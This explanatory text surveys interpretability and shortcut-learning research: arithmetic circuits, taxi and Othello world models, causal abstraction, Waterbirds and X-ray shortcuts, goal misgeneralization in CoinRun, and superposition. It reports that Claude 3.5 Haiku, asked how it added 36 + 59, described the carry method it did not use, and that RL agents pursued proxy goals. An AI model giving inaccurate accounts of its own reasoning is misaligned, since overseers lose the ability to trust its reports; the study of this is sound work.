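Researchers have described arithmetic in language models both as a collection of heuristics and as a general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues identified the neurons that matter most when several open models solve short arithmetic problems. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as a first number within a certain range or a result with a certain last digit, and raise the scores of answers that fit. No single neuron computes the answer. Ablating the neurons whose patterns matched a problem lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of others. The researchers called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

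In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more structure in three models of similar size. These models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They add by combining angles, much as the modular addition network does.

A third study followed a single sum through Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for the model in which learned features take the place of neurons, and traced which features strengthened which others. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

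1. One path works with approximate sizes. It adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and arrives at roughly 92.
2. The other path works with last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to features for results that end in 5.
3. Later features combine the two. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is 3 away from 92 and 85 is 7 away, so the answer is 95.

The rough path only has to be accurate to within 5, because the other path supplies the last digit. Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The model has seen many written explanations of that method, and nothing in its training required its explanation of a sum to match its internal calculation.

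The two paths would also make sense if Claude represented numbers as positions on circles. Each step is 36° on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers and 3.6° on one that repeats every 100.

| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

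A slightly inaccurate reading of the second circle gives only an approximate size, such as 92, but the same inaccuracy on the first circle still gives the right digit. A neuron that responds to results in a certain range would then respond to one arc of the larger circle. On this view, the "heuristics" are pieces of a more general method. This plausibly reconciles the three studies, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study Claude, and the trace is of a substitute model that only approximates Claude.

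### The taxi map

Vafa and colleagues looked for a world model using only a network's outputs. They turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of an origin, a destination, and then directions such as "N" and "NW". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on three kinds of route: the shortest, the shortest after random changes to street lengths, and random walks.

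The compression test checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, as it should if its map is accurate. The distinction test checked whether the network recognised continuations that are possible from one place but not from another. The researchers also forced some networks off their routes by replacing a share of their turns with random legal ones.

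| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

(The first column is rounded. A perfect score for compression or distinction is 1.) The random-walk network did best, but the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and passing over others. For comparison, they reconstructed a map from correct routes to which they had added random errors at the same rate as the network's. That map was much more accurate, so they concluded that the network did not simply have a good map and make occasional slips.

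The same difference appears between Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction and played almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games did badly on all three tests. Random moves lead to many situations that don't come up in skilled play or on direct routes, so rules that work only in the usual situations produce more errors in training.

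In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disputed the verdict on the random-walk network. From its activations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. In a causal test, they changed the taxi's represented position to another intersection one move from the destination. The network then chose the right move from the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It chose that move in none of the cases without the change, and in 8% when they used the activation directions of random intersections. They also found evidence that the network represents streets. When they inserted the direction for one intersection and supplied a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets.

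According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network often fails because it loses track of its position on the map. It stores the intersections in superposition, as overlapping directions. When the signal for the current position is weak, a wrong intersection can become more active, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal only there. The tests made this more likely because the shortest route to the destination was typically 32 moves long, while training trips started about 9 moves away. This explanation also offers a reply to the comparison with random errors, because errors caused by overlapping directions are not random.

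When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the activations represented the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, and the network failed only later, on difficult continuations. The original test therefore measured how reliably the network could continue a trip as well as whether it recognised two routes to the same place.

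The reply does not hold for the other two networks. Only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard in the shortest-route network, and 17.1% in the one trained with altered street lengths. Both networks did represent the direction of the destination, and changing this representation changed their routes. Representing the direction without a good map is enough for many ordinary trips but not for detours.

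### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict a physical system without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network predicted the paths accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further, on a small dataset that gave the force at each point of a path. They reasoned that a network with Newtonian mechanics inside it should quickly extend these few examples in the Newtonian way. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and a computer search for the formula that best described them returned a nonsensical law.

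The result shows that predicting orbits accurately does not guarantee a usable concept of force. One reason may be that the task did not require one. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network can extend a smooth curve from its earlier points without representing the force that bends it. However, the test examines how a network learns a new task from a few examples, so it could miss a representation of force that such brief training fails to use. The taxi dispute shows why it is worth examining activations before concluding that a representation is absent.

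### When a network implements an algorithm

To say that a network adds angles or follows a map is to say that it implements a certain algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this claim precise. They treat both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables in which some determine others. Suppose a mapping τ translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and a second mapping ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every permitted change i,

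τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm and running it.

One example uses two pairs of objects. The task is to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm could first decide whether each pair matches and then compare the two decisions. With each object coded as 0 or 1, a small network could do the same. For a first pair (a, b), two neurons compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Their sum is 0 if the pair matches and 1 if it does not. Two more neurons do this for the second pair. The network then outputs the absolute difference between the two sums, where 0 means "yes".

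One test runs the network on two inputs, then repeats the first run with the first pair's neurons set to the values they had in the second run.

| Run | First pair's neurons | Second pair's neurons | Network's output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1 and 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 (no) | match, no match: no |
| Input 1, 0 and 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (no) | no match, match: no |
| First input, with the first pair's neurons from the second | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) | no match, no match: yes |

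Both inputs lead to "no", but the mixture leads to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. A network that had memorised the 16 possible inputs would be unlikely to contain parts that can be swapped this way.

Trained networks are rarely so orderly. Geiger and others had earlier studied a network that had learned this task, and found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the two decisions. They found the algorithm after rotating the layer's activation space, so that they were reading directions instead of individual neurons. Whether a network implements an algorithm can therefore depend on how complicated a translation is allowed. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, a network implements *every* algorithm for its task. The proof requires only that the network gives the right answers, is large enough, and loses almost no information between layers. Like a complicated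 probe, a flexible enough translation can supply the structure it is supposed to find.

One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. The Othello board passes this stricter test, but the rule may be too strict, because some small networks store information in non-linear ways. Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the broad definition and also ask whether the algorithm predicts behaviour on new inputs. If a network uses the algorithm above to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the same parts should handle arrows pointing up and down. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear translations helped predict whether language models would succeed on new versions of a task. Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard than simplicity alone, because there is no particular reason to expect a translation fitted to one set of inputs to work on another.

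### When a bundle of rules is a model

Chawla and colleagues define a world model in a way that requires only that the hidden state can be reconstructed. This condition is too weak to explain behaviour, because a network may carry information that it never uses. Vafa and colleagues use a formal definition at the other extreme, which requires a network to allow all valid sequences and no others. A network that allowed one illegal Othello move in 10,000 would fail this test, however accurately it represented the board.

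A more useful condition for counting a set of rules as a world model is that the rules share a representation of the situation. Some rules compute this representation and others use it. Different histories that lead to the same situation give it nearly the same value, and changing it once changes all the predictions that depend on it. The Othello network trained on random games largely meets this condition, even though it computes the board with rules as narrow as the one for A4, so its heuristics maintain a world model. A set of rules that each map a familiar sequence of moves directly to a reply would not meet the condition, even if they were equally accurate on ordinary games.

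The condition holds to a degree and over a certain range. Claude adds by combining two partial results into a single answer, which is more organised than a list of memorised sums, but a trace of one sum cannot show how far the method extends. The random-walk taxi network uses a shared map but becomes unreliable after 60 moves if the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such situations made up 0.1% of its training data and 5.4% of the test.

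## How training data and environments bias a learned category

The taxi networks were trained on different kinds of route, and only one learned a map that still worked after detours. Training data affect single categories in a similar way. When two properties occur together in every training example, a network can learn either one, and people cannot tell which from its training errors.

Suppose a classifier trains on 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both get every photograph right, so the loss does not distinguish between them. Real collections usually contain exceptions. In the table below, 5% of each kind of animal stand on the other background, and the animal rule gets 92% of photographs right on either background.

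| Photographs | Number | Background rule correct | Animal rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

The background rule is more accurate on average, although it gets every cow on sand wrong. It would also score higher on a test set collected in the same way, because the proportions would be the same. With 250 photographs of each combination, the background rule's accuracy would drop to 50% and the animal rule's would stay at 92%.

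A network can also mix strategies, using the background for most photographs and memorising the 50 exceptions. It then achieves perfect accuracy in training but still labels new photographs of cows on sand as camels.

### Why the easier property wins

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they generated artificial examples from two hidden numbers. The sign of the first, the core feature, matched the class 90% of the time. The sign of the second, the shortcut, matched it no more often than that. They multiplied each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input space and added the resulting vectors. Scaling up one vector made its feature more available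 without making it more predictive.

Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier would. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut's scale was 64 times larger, they relied on it too heavily even though it was right only 85% of the time. Linear networks showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce it, and further layers increased it. Using some approximations, the researchers also derived mathematically that, among very wide networks with one hidden layer, ReLU networks have the bias and linear networks don't.

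A repeat of the experiment used pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. An image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. This could explain why backgrounds so often become shortcuts, since they usually cover more of a photograph than animals do.

A shortcut's accuracy and how easily a model learns it are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased. Training data with few exceptions to the shortcut therefore makes it both more accurate and easier to learn.

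### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the cow problem into a benchmark called Waterbirds. They placed birds from photographs onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network, ResNet-50, classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, but its accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This *worst-group accuracy* has become the usual measure of reliance on a shortcut.

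The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones, but it had not learned a rule that covered new exceptions. Models trained on two other tasks were also much less accurate in some groups than on average. A network that recognised blond hair in photographs of celebrities was right 94.8% of the time on average and 41.1% in its worst group. Blond men were the rarest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another was right 82.5% of the time on average and 65.7% in its worst group. In its training data, words such as "never" were much more common in contradictions.

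A benchmark built around one shortcut can contain others. The Waterbirds dataset has more landbirds than waterbirds, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that this imbalance also acted as a shortcut, because a network can gain accuracy early in training by favouring the more common class.

### X-rays and the hospitals they came from

In medical data, the shortcut can be something a doctor would not think to look for. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital was a good way to predict the disease. It was also easy, since a network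 trained to name the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

The researchers scored their pneumonia detectors by the probability that an image with pneumonia ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined data from NIH and Mount Sinai, because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH.

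| Test images for the network trained on both hospitals | Score |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Recognizing the hospital doesn't help the network when all the images come from the same one, so the drop from the first row to the next two suggests how much the network gained from telling the hospitals apart.

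To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew several groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia. When the disease was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the hospitals it had trained on. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, performance improved on new images from those two hospitals, but not in Indiana. The groups differed only in where the sick patients came from, so this is better evidence than the simple comparisons between hospitals. Three of those five comparisons showed a significant drop at another hospital, and the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

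Classifiers for COVID-19 had similar problems. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a dataset from a single region, but networks trained on such a dataset also did badly elsewhere. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, researchers tried to remove the known cues by avoiding large age differences between the groups and cropping the images to the lungs, but the networks could still tell the sources apart. The paper suggests that very ill patients may lie down for an X-ray while others stand, or that a COVID-19 ward may have its own machine, which leaves a recognisable trace.

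### Which collection a photograph came from

Ordinary photographs also carry traces of the collection they came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. It was right 84.7% of the time on new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing and an average of 45.4% for 20 machine learning researchers. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

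Liu and He argued that the networks were using more than technical traces. Accuracy stayed above 75% when they added noise or blur to the images, and was still 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They also ruled out memorisation by randomly dividing one collection into three artificial "datasets". Networks could memorise small training sets of this kind, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

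Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that these checks had missed the patterns that resizing leaves in an image's pixels. The collections contain images of different original sizes, which are all shrunk or enlarged to a standard size. When given 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, each of three trained networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp, the collection in which images of that size are most common. Networks trained only on the distortions that resizing produces reached 88–89% accuracy, slightly more than those trained on the photographs themselves.

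To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted the images into three clusters using another network's features, without using the collections' names. The clusters matched the collections only 47% of the time, and they concluded that real differences in content are small. The resizing experiments are convincing, but clustering is a weak test of this conclusion because it groups images by their largest differences, such as whether they show landscapes or products, and can miss a smaller difference that is just as consistent. A linear probe on features from the same network identified the collection 66.9% of the time, although some of that accuracy may also come from image size. Whether it uses content or image size, a network trained on several collections can easily recognise an image's source, which will help it predict the label whenever the two are correlated.

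### Texture or shape

For years, the standard example of a biased visual category was the tendency of image networks to classify objects by texture rather than shape. In experiments published in 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the surface of a clock. They tested convolutional networks, a common type of image network that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The networks, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, mostly gave the label that matched the texture, while people mostly gave the one that matched the shape.

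A network might classify images by texture even though it also represents shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) therefore measured separately how much shape information a network contained and how much that information contributed to its decisions. It also found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally had less texture bias.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the textures in the combined images also carried colours and fragments of outline. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The cue a network follows when forced to choose between shape and texture may also not be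 the one it depends on in ordinary images.

One study removed one kind of cue at a time from 800 photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. A filter smoothed away texture. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted its overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after the texture filter, 83% after the 3 × 3 shuffle, and only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. After the 6 × 6 shuffle, twenty people kept 76% of their accuracy, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern procedure kept 62%.

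The comparison is somewhat uneven because, by the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. The large drop may therefore partly reflect a stronger and less natural change to the image. But the study undermines the idea that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture, since the training procedure made such a large difference. It is also consistent with part of the older result, because networks in both studies depended more than people did on small details.

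The features a network relies on also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those for medical images relied more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent chooses actions, and training strengthens the choices that lead to a reward. The agent learns in an environment, such as a game, where properties can coincide just as they do in a collection of photographs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach that end reliably.

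The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it no longer used them to do what the researchers had rewarded. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Further tests favoured "go right" over the possibility that the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

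Other games separated other properties:

- An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.
- An agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were more keys than chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

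In the last game, the agent came to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. Unlike the coin's position, which was an accidental cue, collecting keys had been a necessary step towards the reward.

### The English prompts that got Russian answers

A small fault in training data can produce a strange category in a large language model. Early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this behavior with autoencoders that turn a model's activations into written descriptions.

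In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but that does not seem enough to explain this. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, they counted how often the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer and how often other foreign languages appeared. The right language came up persistently, long before the model began to write in it, while mentions of the others stayed near zero. This comparison mattered because the descriptions often contain false details. If the tool simply tended to mention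 foreign languages, it would have mentioned the wrong ones too.

Because the references appeared early and persisted, the researchers suspected faulty examples from fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from sample prompts and responses. They thought someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found pairs that matched this description.

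Such pairs could cause the behaviour. Suppose a Russian speaker's question has been translated into English, but the answer is still in Russian. The model has to predict Russian words from an English prompt, so it can infer the answer's language only from indirect evidence about the writer, such as topics, names or phrasing that survived translation. Training on these pairs would reward the model for detecting that evidence and answering in the language it suggests. In the cow and camel example, the labels were correct and the background was accidental, whereas here the faulty responses made the accidental cue the best available guide to the required output.

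The evidence for this explanation is good because the researchers predicted a specific, unusual fault before they found it. The most direct test of whether the faulty pairs caused the switching would be to retrain the model without them.

### Giving rare groups more weight

The most direct remedy is to make rare combinations count for more. Suppose a training set of n examples contains several groups, with n_g examples in group g and an average loss of L_g on them. Standard training minimises

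Σ (n_g / n) L_g

which gives waterbirds on land only about 1.2% of the total weight in Waterbirds. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) instead minimises the largest of the group losses. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues increased the weight of whichever groups had the highest losses as training went on.

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
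|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Contradictions | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

On its own, group DRO barely helped in two of the three tasks. Once a network has memorised the rare examples, their loss is close to zero, so giving them extra weight has little effect. Stopping training early or using much stronger weight decay prevents this in the image tasks, but neither works without group DRO's reweighting. With strong weight decay and standard training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and nothing in its training favoured a rule that covered them.

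Group DRO requires a label for the background of every training image as well as for the bird, so someone must already know the background is the problem. It may also help only with the exact groups in the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the rare group in Waterbirds. Most of the methods it tested then did noticeably worse, and one that had been slightly ahead on the original benchmark dropped by about 34.7%.

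### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a method that needs less computation and leaves most of the network unchanged. Researchers assume that the earlier layers represent both the bird and the background, and that the last layer relies too much on the background, so they retrain only that layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Only this set needs group labels, but the rarest group limits its size. With 56 waterbirds on land, a balanced set of four groups can contain at most 224 images.

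Some studies found that retraining a network's last layer helped even without balanced groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the benefit depended on the mix of groups in the new set. Retraining gave a large improvement over standard training when the mix was more even than in the old set, but no improvement when the mix was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the benefit came from using images the network had not yet fitted. Variants that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. One, for example, gives more weight to images on which the original network did badly, which tend to come from the rare groups.

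Last-layer retraining also depends on whether the earlier layers contain the features the last layer needs. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the network remained susceptible to the shortcut.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

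Other methods try to find the groups automatically. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) presents one that needs no group labels. It was competitive on most benchmarks, though on one it trailed methods that use some group labels. Conditions in medicine are often harder than in these benchmarks. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several remedies using little data and very strong shortcuts. An automatic tool for finding groups performed poorly when the groups were very uneven or the features were complex.

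It was also hard to tell which version of a network was best. Researchers usually choose between versions with a separate validation set, but this set also contains few rare examples. If it includes only four cows on sand, one misclassified photograph lowers the accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points.

The most consistent method in their comparison was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*. It makes small, realistic changes to an image until the network's answer changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For a cow on grass, the method might replace the grass with sand until the network answers "camel". The teacher labels the edited image a cow, and it is added to the training set, which then includes a cow on sand even if the original data had none. The method requires no group labels, but it needs a good image generator and a teacher who can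 recognise the right category in every edited picture. In large experiments, another network that does not use the shortcut can serve as the teacher, but a hospital would usually need a human expert.

### Varying the environment

Another approach is to collect data in which the shortcut is less reliable. *Invariant risk minimization* trains on several environments and favours features that have the same relation to the label in all of them. If 95% of cows stand on grass in one collection and 60% do in another, only the background's relation to the label changes. If the figure is 95% in both, the method cannot distinguish the animal from the background.

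In a game, researchers can create the variation themselves. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and the agent also found coins elsewhere in the level. The maze needed more variation, because the agent kept using the cheese's position until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

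These changes worked because the researchers knew which property to vary. CoinRun's levels already differed in many ways, but this variety did not help while the coin stayed in the same place. With Claude, nobody could have grouped the faulty examples by the original language of their prompts before suspecting that someone had translated the prompts.

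## How concepts are stored in neurons and directions

To find out whether a network relies on the cow or on the grass, researchers need to know where in its activations to look. If each concept had its own neuron, they could read the neurons one by one. But a network can also spread a concept over many neurons as a direction, like the stripe direction in the invented three-neuron layer. In late 2026, several studies challenged the assumption, which most interpretability researchers had held for several years, that language models spread out nearly everything in this way.

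### Directions as the unit of storage

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. In the strong version, this is true of every concept, and an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here φᵢ is the direction of feature i, and αᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input. In the weak version of the hypothesis, only some concepts are stored this way. Barez and colleagues see good support for the weak version, since linear probes and steering along single directions succeed for many concepts. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that fails in some settings. For example, numbers that networks store as positions on a circle need at least two directions each.

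Networks might store features along directions because most of their arithmetic consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results, and one such step is enough to read a feature stored this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known example from word vectors: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

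The formula implies that adding two directions combines their features, and that a longer step along one direction means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found exceptions to both. Hewitt used training to search for steering vectors and found one that steered a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the vector's strength. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but adding them together steered towards an unrelated third task.

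These vectors came from a search for exactly this behaviour, so they do not show that the features a model uses in ordinary text behave the same way. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined which vectors count as natural, and that trained vectors generally steer better than differences between average activations. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But the experiments weaken the common inference that if a vector successfully steers a model toward a concept, the model stores the concept along that vector.

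A neuron is also a direction, the one along which only that neuron's number changes. In some layers, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own sum. This sets the neuron directions apart from other directions, and it may be a reason for single neurons to match concepts. The residual stream has no such operation. If every vector in the stream were rotated and the weights that read from and write to it were adjusted to match, the model's outputs would stay the same. There is therefore no particular reason for a single number in the stream to match a concept.

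### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a network may have use for many more features. In *superposition*, it stores the extra ones along directions that overlap slightly.

High-dimensional spaces have a surprising amount of room for this. For two random directions, the chance that the cosine of the angle between them is larger than ε, in either direction, is at most

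2e^(−dε²/2)

With 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.2, this is about four in a billion. A set of 20,000 random directions contains about 200 million pairs, so the expected number of pairs with an overlap larger than 0.2 is below one. At least one such set must therefore have no such pairs, so all of its directions are within 12° of a right angle to one another. With 2,000 dimensions, the same calculation allows more than 400 million directions.

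Overlap between directions causes *interference*. If two directions have a cosine of 0.2 and only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along the second direction gives 0.2 instead of 0. Errors from different features add up, and for random directions in d dimensions, k features present at strength 1 produce a typical error of about √(k/d). With 1,000 dimensions and 50 features present, the error is 0.22, small enough to distinguish a present feature from an absent one. With all 20,000 features present, the error is 4.5, and the readings are useless. Superposition therefore requires features to be *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Many features of text probably are sparse, since most sentences have nothing to do with zebras or the Golden Gate Bridge.

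Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a small network to squeeze n features into a shorter list of m numbers and then recover them. The data were artificial. Each feature xᵢ was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computed

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and Wᵀ reads each feature along the direction that wrote it. The loss, added up over all examples, was

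L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

with Iᵢ for the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without ReLU stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest, however sparse the features were. The version with ReLU did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, as pairs pointing in opposite directions, and then formed more complicated arrangements as sparsity increased further.

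### Three features in two dimensions

A smaller case shows why the network's choice depends on sparsity. Suppose that three features are equally important and each is present with probability p. A network with two dimensions has at least three options:

- It can store features 1 and 2 along (1, 0) and (0, 1), drop feature 3, and always guess its average value.
- It can store feature 1 along (1, 0) and the other two as an opposite pair, along (0, 1) and (0, −1).
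- It can arrange all three in a triangle, along (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

In the triangle, the directions are 120° apart and the dot product of any two is −½. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then h = (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. Without ReLU, the outputs for the two absent features would each be off by ½. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, then h = (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

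When b = 0 for the features the network stores, the average loss over all possible feature values is p/3 − p²/4 for dropping a feature, p²/3 for the opposite pair, and 3p²/8 + p³/8 for the triangle.

| Each feature is present | Drop feature 3 | Opposite pair | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Half of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.109 |
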